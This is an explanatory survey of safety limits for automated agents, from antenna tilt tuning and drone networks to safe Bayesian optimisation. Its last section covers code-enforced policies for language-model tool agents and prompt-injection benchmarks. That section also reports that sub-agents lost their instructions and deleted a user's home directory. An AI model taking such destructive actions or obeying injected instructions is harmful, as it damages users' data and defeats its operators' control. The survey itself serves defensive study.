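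Writing the formula correctly is also hard. One of the paper's examples is supposed to mean that an antenna "never overshoots", which means it never sends its signal too far into other cells. But the formula uses "eventually" where it needs "always", so it only requires the antenna to stop overshooting at some point. A shield would enforce the formula as written, even where it differs from what the engineer intended. Research on translating requirements into formulas continues, for example in *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026).

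### Results from live networks

Ericsson's *AI* describes two earlier trials on live networks. In Málaga, an agent trained in a simulator adjusted the antenna tilt of 127 MásMóvil cells in eight rounds over five weeks. In southern Switzerland, agents reduced the power of 100 Swisscom cells and then adjusted their tilts, with the aim of keeping coverage and quality at their existing levels.

More recently, SoftBank (2026) reported testing an antenna control system with Ericsson at Expo 2025 in Osaka. Every minute, the system used data on users' locations to judge whether an event was taking place, and switched the antennas to a suitable coverage pattern. The companies had tried several patterns in advance and trained the system on the results. The system now runs at several large venues in Japan.

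In *Towards Environment-Aware 6G Network Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the beam, tilt and power settings of one working base station. They chose the new settings using a map of predicted signal strength, which they built from a three-dimensional model of the area and corrected with measurements.

| Trial | Main result | Published evidence on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MásMóvil | 12% more throughput in busy hours | none |
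| Swisscom | 20% less transmission power, 5.5% more throughput | none beyond the stated aim |
| SoftBank | 24% more throughput during events (76.9 to 95.5 Mbit/s) | none |
| Chen and colleagues | 5.71 dB more received power on average | stronger signal in all 48 grid squares measured |

The first three trials are good evidence that automated tuning can improve throughput in real networks, although the figures come from the companies involved. They don't show that the agents kept to a coverage floor, because an average can rise while some users lose service, as in the invented example.

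Chen and colleagues provide better evidence on coverage. Signal power in the weakest tenth of the squares rose by 5.64 dB, almost as much as the average did. But they measured only one route through the area they wanted to improve, so users elsewhere may have lost signal. The planner could also raise the power of the reference signal they measured, so some of the gain may come from extra power instead of better-aimed antennas.

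Ericsson also sells a tilt optimiser based on reinforcement learning and claims 11% more throughput in a congested area. According to the product listing, it is not "closed loop", which suggests that an engineer still approves changes.

### Language models that choose antenna settings

Xu and colleagues gave the task to two agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model. One agent proposes a tilt and beam shape for each base station. A ray-tracing simulator then calculates the resulting signals, and the other agent diagnoses the problems and suggests what to try next.

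The hard limits apply to the agents' actions. The agents must pick each antenna's configuration from a library of 1,693 that the researchers had already checked against limits on power and on stray radiation outside the main beam. Ordinary code rejects any proposal with a missing or unlisted configuration, so only valid configurations reach the simulator, whatever the language model suggests. With five base stations, the library still allows about 14 quadrillion combinations.

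Coverage is the objective, not a limit. The agents try to minimise the share of users whose SINR is below 0 dB:

| Simulated area | Starting configuration | Language-model agents | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston street, 5 base stations | 14.6% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Standard test scene, 4 base stations | 28.3% | 1.6% | 4.5% |

In Boston, the agents did no better than Bayesian optimisation, a conventional search method. When Xu and colleagues moved the users to new random positions, the agents' figure rose to 8.9%.

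A change can improve total coverage while reducing it in some areas. One accepted change in Boston restored service to 39 users and cut off 26 others, which reduced the share without service from 10.3% to 9.0%. In one part of the street, the number without service fell from 14 to 2, while in another it rose from 11 to 14. A floor on total coverage would have allowed this change, but a rule that no area may lose coverage would have blocked it. Operators who care about particular places, such as a hospital, need separate floors for them.

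### Flying base stations

After an earthquake or flood, drones can carry temporary base stations. The planner then has to choose the antennas' positions as well as their settings. Each drone also needs a radio path to the command centre, either direct or through other drones.

In *Combinatorial optimization of connected UAV communication bridges for emergency response*, Vandelli and Dragoni (2026) choose drone positions from a list of candidate sites. A few drones form a connected backbone, and each of the others must be within range of a backbone drone. The goal is to cover as much ground as possible with little interference.

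Drones must stay close enough to communicate but far enough apart that their coverage doesn't overlap, and these goals conflict. In the model, each drone covers a circle about 150 m in radius and can communicate with drones up to 330 m away, or 2.2 times that radius. Two linked drones therefore have to be between 300 m and 330 m apart to avoid any overlap. Closer pairs can avoid interference by using different frequencies.

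In one simulation, the planner placed 12 drones among 16 candidate sites in a square kilometre. Using two backbone drones left one of the 12 disconnected, while three were enough to connect them all. With two frequencies, the best plan still had two interfering pairs, but adding a third frequency removed the interference.

Vandelli and Dragoni found no straightforward way to write connectivity as a linear hard limit, so they reward connections heavily in the objective. This makes connectivity a soft limit, so the planner could return a plan with a disconnected drone. A hard version is possible with extra variables, for example by requiring one unit of imaginary flow to travel from the command centre to each drone, using only links between occupied sites. That would probably take longer to solve, but checking a finished plan for disconnected drones is quick.

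Solving time matters because rescuers move. Vandelli and Dragoni want new positions within 10 to 100 seconds, but the time to find an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of sites. When they tested stopping the solver early, most plans were connected within a few seconds, and the remaining time mainly improved the choice of frequencies. An operator could therefore use an early plan that passes the connectivity check and accept some interference.

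*Learn to Access and Backhaul the Sky* (2026) instead puts throughput and coverage in the objective and makes the capacity of the links between drones a constraint, because a drone with a strong signal is of little use if it cannot pass the data on.

### Routing a delivery drone where it has a signal

A delivery drone flying beyond its pilot's sight usually needs a radio link to receive commands. An operator can treat places with a weak signal as no-fly zones, and the shape of these zones depends on where the base stations are.

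In *Co-planning of Flight Corridors and Communication Infrastructure for Urban Drone Logistics Networks*, He, Wang and Gao (2026) planned routes and base stations together for Kwun Tong, a dense district of Hong Kong. Their simulated network linked four landing sites with six routes at a height of 50 m. At every point on a route, the signal had to be at least 100 times as strong as the noise (20 dB).

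For each set of base stations, the planner:

1. uses ray tracing to predict the signal at each point;
2. marks every point below the threshold as closed;
3. checks whether all the landing sites are in the same connected open area, and rejects the set of base stations if they are not;
4. finds the shortest routes through the open area with A*, avoiding buildings.

The third step is much quicker than a route search, so the planner can discard many bad layouts cheaply.

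With four well-placed base stations, the six routes were 178.5 m longer in total than the 6,277.9 m needed to avoid buildings alone, an increase of 2.8%. A simpler method placed stations to cover the largest area, which is of little use to the drones if a gap separates the landing sites. It produced much longer routes, and with only two stations it found no feasible set of routes, although He and colleagues' method did.

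The small detour therefore depends on choosing where the base stations go. An operator that must use an existing network may face longer detours or have no legal route. The guarantee also holds only in the simulation, which ignores interference between base stations and leaves no margin for errors in the signal map.

*Maximizing UAV Cellular Connectivity with Reinforcement Learning for BVLoS Path Planning* (2025) treats the signal as a soft limit. It balances connectivity against distance, so a drone could cross a dead zone if that shortened the route enough. *Handover-Aware URLLC UAV Trajectory Planning* (2025) plans under strict link requirements, using the graphs of convex sets from the section on geographic limits. It also tries to reduce how often the drone switches between base stations.

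Operators can also adapt the network to the drones. *Data-driven Optimization and Transfer Learning for Cellular Network Antenna Configurations* (2025) optimises 48 cells in a model of a British operator's network that includes drone corridors, and allows antennas to tilt up as well as down.

All these methods depend on knowing where the signal is adequate. *Trajectory Optimization for Cellular-Connected UAV in Complex Environment with Partial CKM* (2025) starts with an incomplete map and penalises time spent without a signal. A heavier penalty made the simulated drone's route more winding. As repeated flights filled in the map, the planner found more places with a good signal, and the drone made fewer unnecessary detours and flew less distance without a signal. But it sometimes lost its link while exploring, which a hard limit would not allow. If the planner instead kept the drone out of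 every unmeasured square, the drone would stay connected but might never discover a shorter route.

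## Learning where the safe region ends without leaving it

An agent that keeps to settings it has already measured will never find a better one, but if it tries new settings at random, it will sometimes break a limit. Safe exploration methods begin with a safe starting set, a few settings that engineers already know are safe. The agent uses measurements from these settings to predict which neighbouring settings are also safe, tries one, and uses the result to predict a little further.

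These methods suit systems with slow trials. Measuring the effect of a new antenna setting on a live network can take up to a day, according to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*. An agent therefore has time for only tens of trials, while reinforcement learning often needs many thousands.

### Predicting the next setting with a Gaussian process

In the two-mast example from the previous section, users at the edge of the cell lose service when their signal falls below −110 dBm. Suppose the agent doesn't know how tilt affects the signal and can only set a tilt and measure the result. It can choose whole degrees from 4° to 10°, and throughput rises with tilt. Engineers know that 4° is safe, and the edge signal at that tilt is 3.5 dB above the limit.

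A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. For every setting, it gives an estimate and a standard deviation, and it treats the errors as following a bell curve. It assumes that similar settings give similar results. In a common version, the correlation between two settings a distance d apart is

ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ controls how far apart two settings must be before their results can differ a lot. Suppose the model starts with an estimate of zero everywhere and a standard deviation of κ. After one precise measurement y, its estimate at distance d is ρy, and its standard deviation is κ√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the model's prior correlation between results at two settings that far apart.

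With ℓ = 4° and κ = 4 dB, the measurement at 4° gives an estimated margin of 3.4 dB at 5°, with a standard deviation of 1.0 dB. At 8°, the estimated margin is 2.1 dB, but the standard deviation is 3.2 dB, so the agent can't tell whether that tilt is safe.

### SafeOpt step by step

Sui and colleagues introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in 2015 for problems with a minimum acceptable performance. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to several limits that are separate from the objective. The version they used in practice works as follows:

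1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements of the objective and of each limit.
2. For every setting, calculate confidence bounds, which are the estimate plus and minus β standard deviations.
3. Form the safe set from the settings whose lower bound clears the threshold for every limit, together with the safe starting set.
4. Within the safe set, find the candidates worth trying. Some may improve the result, because their upper bound on the objective is at least as high as the best lower bound of any safe setting. Others may enlarge the safe set, because a good measurement there would bring in at least one new setting.
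5. Try the candidate with the widest confidence range, add the measurement, and repeat.

The original algorithm also used a bound on how steeply each function can change, which is hard to specify in practice. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes a version without it.

In the tilt example, let β be 2 and let the measurement noise have a standard deviation of 0.1 dB. For simplicity, suppose that every measurement happens to be exact. This table gives the lower bound on the spare signal, in decibels:

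| Tilts measured so far | 5° | 6° | 7° | 8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 1.4 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −4.2 |
| 4° and 5° | measured | 1.4 | −0.5 | −2.6 |
| 4° to 6° | measured | measured | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| 4° to 7° | measured | measured | measured | −0.7 |

Each trial shows that one more tilt is safe to try, until the agent reaches 7° and stops. It is right to stop there, because the signal at 8° would be 0.3 dB too weak. The agent has found the best tilt that meets the coverage floor, without ever cutting off a user.

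Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with a stated probability, no trial breaks a limit in the version with the slope bound. They also proved that, after enough trials, the agent comes within a chosen tolerance of the best setting it can reach safely. For the version without the slope bound, they proved only the safety result.

### Better settings beyond a gap

An agent that tries only settings it can show to be safe may miss the best safe setting. Suppose that 10° were also safe and gave higher throughput, because a building reflected the signal toward the edge of the cell at that tilt. Measurements up to 7° would not be enough to show that 10° is safe, so the agent would have to try 8° or 9° first, and both would cut users off.

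*BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to unstable combustion, notes that the algorithm may have difficulty when the safe settings form separate regions and the starting set does not include points from all of them. More trials don't solve this problem. An engineer who knows of a safe setting in a missing region can add it to the starting set. Otherwise, the agent needs information from another source, such as a simulator or a similar system.

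### A limit that missed the danger

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a real quadrotor whose controller had two adjustable parameters. The drone had to move one metre, and the only limit was that it must not perform much worse than with its sluggish initial settings. In 30 flights, the agent found settings that gave a fast, smooth response without trying any that broke the limit, although the range it searched included some that would certainly have crashed the drone.

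They then switched to a more sophisticated controller and again limited only the performance score, which this time measured how closely the drone followed the commanded position. Aggressive settings scored well but amplified errors in the sensor readings. The algorithm classified some of these settings as safe because they met the limit, which did not account for what makes a quadrotor crash. The researchers stopped after the first serious crash.

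When the researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, the agent stopped exploring before it reached the dangerous settings. In a later test, they used data from flying in a circle at 1 m/s to find safe settings for higher speeds, and worked up to 1.8 m/s without breaking a limit.

### Borrowing data from a similar antenna

Ericsson applied SafeOpt to mobile networks in February 2026 with an algorithm called CoSBO. Its agent adjusts either the tilt or the horizontal width of an antenna's beam, while keeping to a coverage floor. To reduce the number of trials, it borrows data from another part of the network:

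1. The agent compares how beam width affects performance in its own area and in other areas.
2. It picks the area with the highest correlation.
3. It copies ten data points on tilt from that area into its own model, with less weight than its own measurements will have.
4. It then runs SafeOpt as usual.

This assumes that two areas that respond alike to beam width will also respond alike to tilt.

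The researchers built 15 simulated networks from five city maps and three levels of traffic. They ran each method for 60 trials from each of 10 safe starting points. With data from the most similar area, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt, which would save about a week at one trial a day. For beam width, the two methods' results largely overlapped, although CoSBO was slightly ahead in the early trials. When the researchers deliberately gave CoSBO data from the least similar areas, it did about as well as SafeOpt.

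A random search without the limit approached the best result faster than either method. An operator who stays within the limit therefore needs extra days of trials, even with borrowed data. The comparison is only a rough guide to this delay, because the random search's best results could include settings that broke the limit.

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports how quickly each method improved but not how many trials broke the limit, so it is unclear whether borrowing data makes the search less safe. In one of its examples, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions, so the agent could explore on both sides of gaps that would have stopped SafeOpt. But if the two areas differ in an important way, one of those regions may not be safe. The paper suggests requiring a minimum correlation before the agent borrows data.

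The simulations also gave the agent an advantage by scaling every function with its true highest and lowest values, which the operator of a real network would have to estimate.

### Learning from the logs before intervening

SafeOpt needs a starting set of settings known to be safe, and it treats the system as a black box. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, find the first safe settings from a network's operating records, using knowledge of how the network's parts affect one another. Their method is for networks that run much of the base stations' processing as software on shared servers, where the operator has to decide, for example, how many processor cores to give each part.

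The aim is to map the safe region, not to find the best setting in it. A setting belongs to the true safe region S if the network meets its requirements with probability at least δ when the operator chooses that setting. The method looks for an estimated region Ŝ by solving

maximise size(Ŝ) subject to P(Ŝ lies inside S) ≥ α and total cost of trials ≤ C

Here α is the required confidence and C is the budget for trials. Once the operator has this region, a planner can use it as a hard limit.

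**The passive phase.** At first, the agent only observes. Ordinary records can mislead it, because operators choose settings for a reason. Suppose that traffic is light half the time and heavy the other half, and that operators use one core in 90% of the light periods and two cores in 90% of the heavy ones. These invented figures show how often the network meets its requirements:

| | One core | Two cores |
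|---|---|---|
| In light traffic | 95% | 99% |
| In heavy traffic | 50% | 85% |
| Average in the records | 90.5% | 86.4% |
| If the operator always used this setting | 72.5% | 92% |

If the requirement is 80%, only the two-core setting is safe. One core also looks safe in the records, and better than two, because operators mostly used it when traffic was light.

A causal graph, which is a diagram of what affects what, shows that traffic influences both the choice of cores and the result. The agent can then correct for traffic by averaging over its usual levels:

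P(success if the operator sets c) = Σ P(success | c, traffic) × P(traffic)

The graph for the network that Hammar and colleagues studied has 220 variables and 367 links.

In the active phase, the agent uses the corrected estimates as the starting point for a Gaussian process. It adds a setting to the estimated region when the lower confidence bound on the setting's probability of success is at least δ. Within that region, it tries the setting with the most uncertainty per unit of cost, then updates the model.

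Hammar and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated group of servers that had to respond to requests within 50 milliseconds. The method needed about 6 unsafe trials to converge, while constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method each needed more than 60,000. The comparison is uneven because the two reinforcement-learning methods searched for a policy that used little processing power and memory instead of mapping the safe region, and they had no causal graph to start from.

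Some unsafe trials were to be expected, because δ and α were both 0.8. With δ = 0.8, a setting counts as safe even if it breaks the requirements 20% of the time. With α = 0.8, there may also be a 20% chance that the estimated region includes settings outside the true one. The budget allowed at most 40 trials, so the six unsafe ones made up at least 15%. An operator with strict service agreements would need much higher values of both, which would slow the learning.

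The researchers then used a 5G testbed with four software base stations and virtual radio links. They set δ to 0.8 and α to 0.7, and collected 168 hours of records before the first trial.

| | Processor cores | Moving users between cells |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could set | 0.3 to 3 cores for each component | the difference in load that triggers a move, from 0 to 5 |
| Requirements | throughput above 5 Mbit/s and power below 95 W | variation in packet delay below 3.75 ms |
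| Range covered by the records | 0.6 to 1 core | the entire range |
| Unsafe trials needed | several | almost none |
| Benefit of starting from the records | little | about ten times fewer unsafe trials |

The tenfold improvement therefore depends on records that already cover most of the range. An operator that has never varied a setting will learn little about it from the logs.

The correction also depends on a correct causal graph. If the graph in the example left out the link between traffic and the choice of cores, the agent would use the 90.5% figure and start with an unsafe setting. Hammar and colleagues tested some of the independence relations that their graph implies and found no significant conflict with the data. However, tests on the recorded variables can miss weak links and cannot rule out every unrecorded cause.

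### How the guarantee depends on smoothness

All these predictions assume that the unknown function is smooth. In the tilt example, a length scale of 16° instead of 4° would make the model treat 8° as safe after the first measurement at 4°. The CoSBO paper reports a similar effect from increasing the length scale from 1 to 4. The search for the best tilt improved, but the paper cautions that the larger safe region also raises the risk of choosing an unsafe setting.

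The choice of measurement also matters. The example used signal strength, which falls gradually as the antenna tilts down. The number of users with an adequate signal does not change until 8°, where it drops suddenly. An agent that monitored only this count would get no warning before the drop, and a smooth model might predict that 8° was safe.

The guarantee also requires a large enough β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that users of SafeOpt had replaced the theoretical value with a convenient constant, usually 2, 3 or 4, which makes the guarantee void. Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone tests and CoSBO both used a constant. A valid value is

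β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here R bounds the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance in the model, I is the identity matrix, K contains the model's covariances between the tested settings, and δ is now the permitted probability of failure. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, which grows with the function's size and with how sharply it varies relative to the model's assumptions.

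Fiedler and colleagues consider B the main obstacle because they know of no way to derive it from what engineers know about a real system. To test the effect of a wrong B, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. The versions that used B had a permitted failure probability of 1%. Performance is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold that the agent achieved.

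| Method | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

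With B set too low, violations averaged less than 1%, but the risk for the worst function was 13 times the permitted level. The worst case matters because an operator has only one system, and the guarantee is supposed to hold for whichever function describes it. Setting B too high avoided violations, but the agent could not begin exploring in most runs.

The last row is their proposed remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It ignores the Gaussian process when it decides what is safe. After measuring y at setting x, it treats a setting x′ as safe if

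y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ threshold

E is the largest possible measurement error, and L is the steepest possible slope. If both bounds are correct, the agent never tries an unsafe setting. The agent still uses the Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings, so a poor model can slow the search but not make it unsafe. However, Fiedler and colleagues could not prove that the agent will explore everything it safely could.

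In the tilt example, suppose L is 2 dB per degree and E is 0.2 dB. From 4°, the rule allows tilts up to 5.6°, so the agent tries 5°, and from there it tries 6°. From 6°, where 2.1 dB remains, the rule allows tilts only up to 6.9°, so the agent stops one degree short of the best tilt. If the antenna could move in half-degree steps, the agent would reach 7°.

Engineers understand slopes better than norms, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving L from physics or detailed simulations. Estimating L from safe trials is risky. For example, near a tilt of 4°, the signal falls by only about 0.5 dB per degree, and an agent that used this slope as L would consider every tilt up to 10° safe. In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the function itself and added 10%, which an operator could not do with an unknown system.

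*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the slope bound L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Which approach is better probably depends on the system. A slope bound seems reasonable for an antenna, whose beam shape is well known, but it would be harder to justify for the delay of a program on a busy server.

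Hammar and colleagues' proof also needs a bound on the norm. It multiplies the standard deviation by

√(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/(1 − α)))

where t is the number of observations and γ measures how much they can reveal. With ten observations, α = 0.8 and γ = 1, the multiplier is at least 134. Hardly any setting could pass such a strict test after a few trials, so the experiments presumably used a smaller multiplier that the proof does not cover. Hammar and colleagues say that setting α to 1 would prevent all unsafe trials. According to this formula, it would make the multiplier infinite, so the agent could not try anything uncertain.

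SafeOpt also becomes impractical with more than about three adjustable parameters, because it checks every combination of their values on a grid. It could not practically tune the 21 cells of the earlier example together. Fiedler and colleagues offer a version of their method that searches the safe region without a grid, but it still needs more trials as the number of parameters grows.

### Systems that change while the agent learns

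A setting that was safe last month may not be safe now, because traffic grows and new buildings block signals. The guarantees above hold only if the system stays the same, so an agent that relies on old measurements can break a limit without trying anything new.

An agent can allow for this by trusting measurements less as they age. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) modifies SafeOpt by subtracting an allowance for change over time as well as one for the distance between settings. In the tilt example, the signal at 7° has 1.0 dB to spare, or 0.8 dB after allowing for measurement error. If conditions could weaken the signal by up to 0.1 dB a day, the agent could rely on that measurement for eight days before having to measure again or return to a lower tilt.

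In a second simulation, Hammar and colleagues gradually increased the load, which made the safe region shrink and change shape. Their method adapted, but it needed about 20 unsafe trials instead of 6, and the region it found was a quarter of the size. Their proof that the estimates converge does not apply to a changing system.

Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *inRAN*, designed a method for changing conditions. They tested it on a working 5G network with one user device, which sent images to a server for object recognition. The agent had to use as little radio capacity as possible while keeping the delay below 500 milliseconds at least 70% of the time.

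The agent uses ten small neural networks, each trained on a different sample of the data, instead of a Gaussian process. It averages their predictions to get an estimate and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. After each round, it retrains the networks on new data while limiting how far they move from what they learned earlier. It also adjusts the delay threshold when actual performance differs from the target. The researchers added a margin by making the agent plan for 80% instead of 70%.

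The table shows the share of rounds in which at least 70% of delays were short enough:

| Method | First test, 300 rounds | Longer test, 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| inRAN | 92.67% | 95.80% |
| Look-up table of earlier measurements | 77.33% | 85.50% |
| Gaussian process with a penalty for violations | 55.67% | 64.15% |

The weakest method treated the delay requirement as a soft limit and sometimes saved capacity by exceeding it. inRAN did much better, but it still missed the target in 22 of the first 300 rounds. It took about ten rounds on average to adapt to a change, and its predictions could be wrong during that time. Even in a successful round, up to 30% of responses could be too slow.

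Zhao and colleagues therefore show that an agent can recover quickly when the boundary moves, but they don't show that it can avoid crossing it. In the longer test, each decision took an average of 25 seconds, mostly for retraining on an ordinary processor. They expect graphics processors to cut this to a few seconds, but the agent will still be using an outdated model whenever conditions change faster than it can retrain.

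## AI agents that act through software: permissions, budgets and specifications

An agent built on a language model chooses tool calls, whereas the agents in the earlier sections mostly choose numbers, such as a speed or a tilt angle. A tool call names a program, such as send_money, and supplies its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. The model reads the user's request and the results of earlier calls, proposes the next call, and repeats this until it finishes the task.

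Most of the earlier methods rely on measuring the distance to a limit. A drone can slow down as it approaches a fence, and an antenna can stay 1 dB above its limit. Tool calls have no such measure of distance. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by one character from a command that deletes a customer database, and there is no intermediate command to try first. The actions are also open-ended, because an argument can be any text, including an entire program.

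Whether a tool call does harm depends on the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google system for limiting such agents, gives send_money as an example. The call is appropriate if the user asked the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule would have to either allow the theft or block the refund.

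Designers therefore write the envelope as a list of permitted tools and arguments, spending and rate limits, and irreversible steps that need a person's approval. Such lists work best with narrow tools, because ordinary code can easily check the amount in a call to send_money, while the effects of an arbitrary Python script are hard to predict.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

The simplest way to limit a language model is to write the limit in its prompt. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) calls this a best-effort approach, because nothing guarantees that the model will comply. The model can also lose the instruction if its context, the text it is working with, grows too long. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of software engineering agents, reports that one agent started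 several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents lost their instructions when their contexts overflowed, and they deleted the user's home directory.

Prompt limits still help. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write three to five safety limits for each task and then search for a plan that respected them. On simulated tool tasks with GPT-4, a model from 2023, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 22% to 7%, while the average helpfulness score fell only from 7.57 to 7.28. Newer models may do better, but these limits are still soft, meaning that a model can break them.

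To enforce a hard limit, designers put an ordinary program between the agent and its tools. The program checks every proposed call and runs only those that the policy allows. It is a safety filter, but it can't replace a forbidden call with the closest allowed one, because actions such as sending an email have no clear measure of closeness. Instead, it blocks the call and explains why, asks a person, or stops the agent. Designers can also hide forbidden tools from the model, which works like an action mask.

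According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), developers' limits are enforced by programs, while end users' limits usually remain instructions that the model has to follow.

### A policy for an antenna assistant

Suppose an operator lets an assistant retune 12 antennas in one district. Each antenna serves 100 users, 20 of them at the edge of its cell, and engineers expect tilts from 4° to 7° to keep everyone connected. This invented policy covers every tool:

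| Tool call | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| read_settings(cell) | the cell is in the district or next to it | block and explain |
| predict_users(cell, tilt) | the cell is in the district, and the day's simulations will cost no more than €20 in total | block until the next day |
| set_tilt(cell, tilt) | the cell is in the district; the tilt is from 4° to 7° and within 1° of the current one; a prediction for this change shows at least 95 connected users; the assistant has made fewer than three changes that day | block and explain |
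| restore_last(cell) | the assistant has changed this cell | block and explain |
| set_power(cell, level) | an engineer has approved this level for this cell | ask an engineer |
| any other tool | never | block and explain |

Some of these conditions need only the call's arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, express such conditions as rules like this one:

allow set_tilt when {cell in [H1, …, H12] and 4 ≤ tilt and tilt ≤ 7}

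Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a "forbid" rule overrides an "allow" rule. If the assistant proposes an antenna tilt of 10° to raise throughput, the program blocks it, whatever reasons the assistant gives.

The one-degree limit and the required prediction depend on earlier calls, so the program has to remember their results. Sapien does this by describing permitted sequences of calls. In simplified form, the tilt rule becomes:

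read_settings@s . predict_users@p . set_tilt(within 1° of s, if p ≥ 95)

The full stops mean "then", and @s and @p store the results for later checks.

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, uses Datalog, a language of if-then rules. The approval rule for transmission power could be:

Deny(a) :- ChangesPower(a), not Approved(a)

This blocks action a if a changes the power and nobody has approved it. FORGE also tracks which earlier messages and results may have influenced each action. A rule can therefore block an outgoing email that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, but allow one that depends only on public information.

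The daily cap limits the damage if the permitted range and the predictions are both wrong. If each bad change cuts off a cell's 20 edge users, at most 60 users lose service that day. Caps on totals can also catch a series of calls that each look harmless. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, which may be fraud even though one such transfer is normal.

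The policy puts no daily cap on restore_last, because a cap could block the fallback during an outage. The operator should also run a separate program that counts connected users after each change and restores the old setting if the count falls below 95, so that recovery doesn't depend on the assistant noticing its own mistake.

### Who may change the limits

An engineer can write the antenna policy once, but a general assistant keeps receiving new kinds of requests, so Progent and Sapien use a language model to write a policy for each request. Sapien initially shows this model only the request and the tools' documentation, so malicious text in an email or web page cannot influence the policy. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list in an email, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the list.

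Progent can revise its policy as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver checks whether the new policy allows anything the old one did not. For the antenna assistant, Progent could narrow the range from 4°–7° to 4°–6° by itself, but widening it to 4°–8° would need approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval. The operator can let software give that approval, which saves time but weakens the protection.

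Marín and Chaudhary propose a similar one-way rule for limits that adapt to the agent's behaviour. Their system, RiskGate, allows an action x when

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε

S estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, and ε is a safety margin. The other terms estimate risks from changes in the agent's behaviour (U), unequal treatment of different groups (SB), and patterns that appear only across several actions (RG). Automatic controls may tighten the limits or stop the agent, but they may not loosen the limits, so in practice a person would have to loosen them.

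The proposal draws on viability theory, the mathematics behind the recoverable set. Marín and Chaudhary prove that an admissible option always exists under the controls, but only because stopping the agent counts as one. Counting it is reasonable for an antenna assistant, since the antennas keep their last settings when the assistant stops, but a drone cannot simply stop in mid-air.

False alarms are another problem for limits that only tighten. If each one reduces a spending limit by 10%, ten of them leave about 35% of the original budget. People would need to review the limits regularly. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet measured how often, and they leave empirical tests of the whole system to future work.

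### Tasks completed and harm prevented

Researchers have measured how much protection enforced limits give and how many useful tasks they block. Two of the main benchmarks are AgentDojo and Toolathlon. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks, such as managing email and payments, and its attacks use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and over 600 tools. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) instead tested a simulated household robot on hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop.

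| System and test | Harm without limits | Harm with limits | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | robot followed 0% to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the category | 0% | completion fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% | little change |
| Sapien, AgentDojo | all attacks possible | 4.8% to 6.8% possible | 1 to 5 fewer tasks out of 97 |
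| List of allowed tools, AgentDojo | all attacks possible | 13.2% to 17.3% possible | 0 to 2 fewer tasks out of 97 |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | all attacks possible | 35.4% possible | success rate within 4% of the unrestricted agent's |
| List of allowed tools, Toolathlon | all attacks possible | 67.6% possible | fewer tasks completed than with Sapien |

The figures for Progent and Sapien are not directly comparable. Shi and colleagues counted successful attacks on an agent using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the model's own resistance also helped prevent attacks. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is much harder to pass and better measures what the policy itself contributes.

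Progent's result also understates how well it blocks attacks, because Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request to widen the policy. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded.

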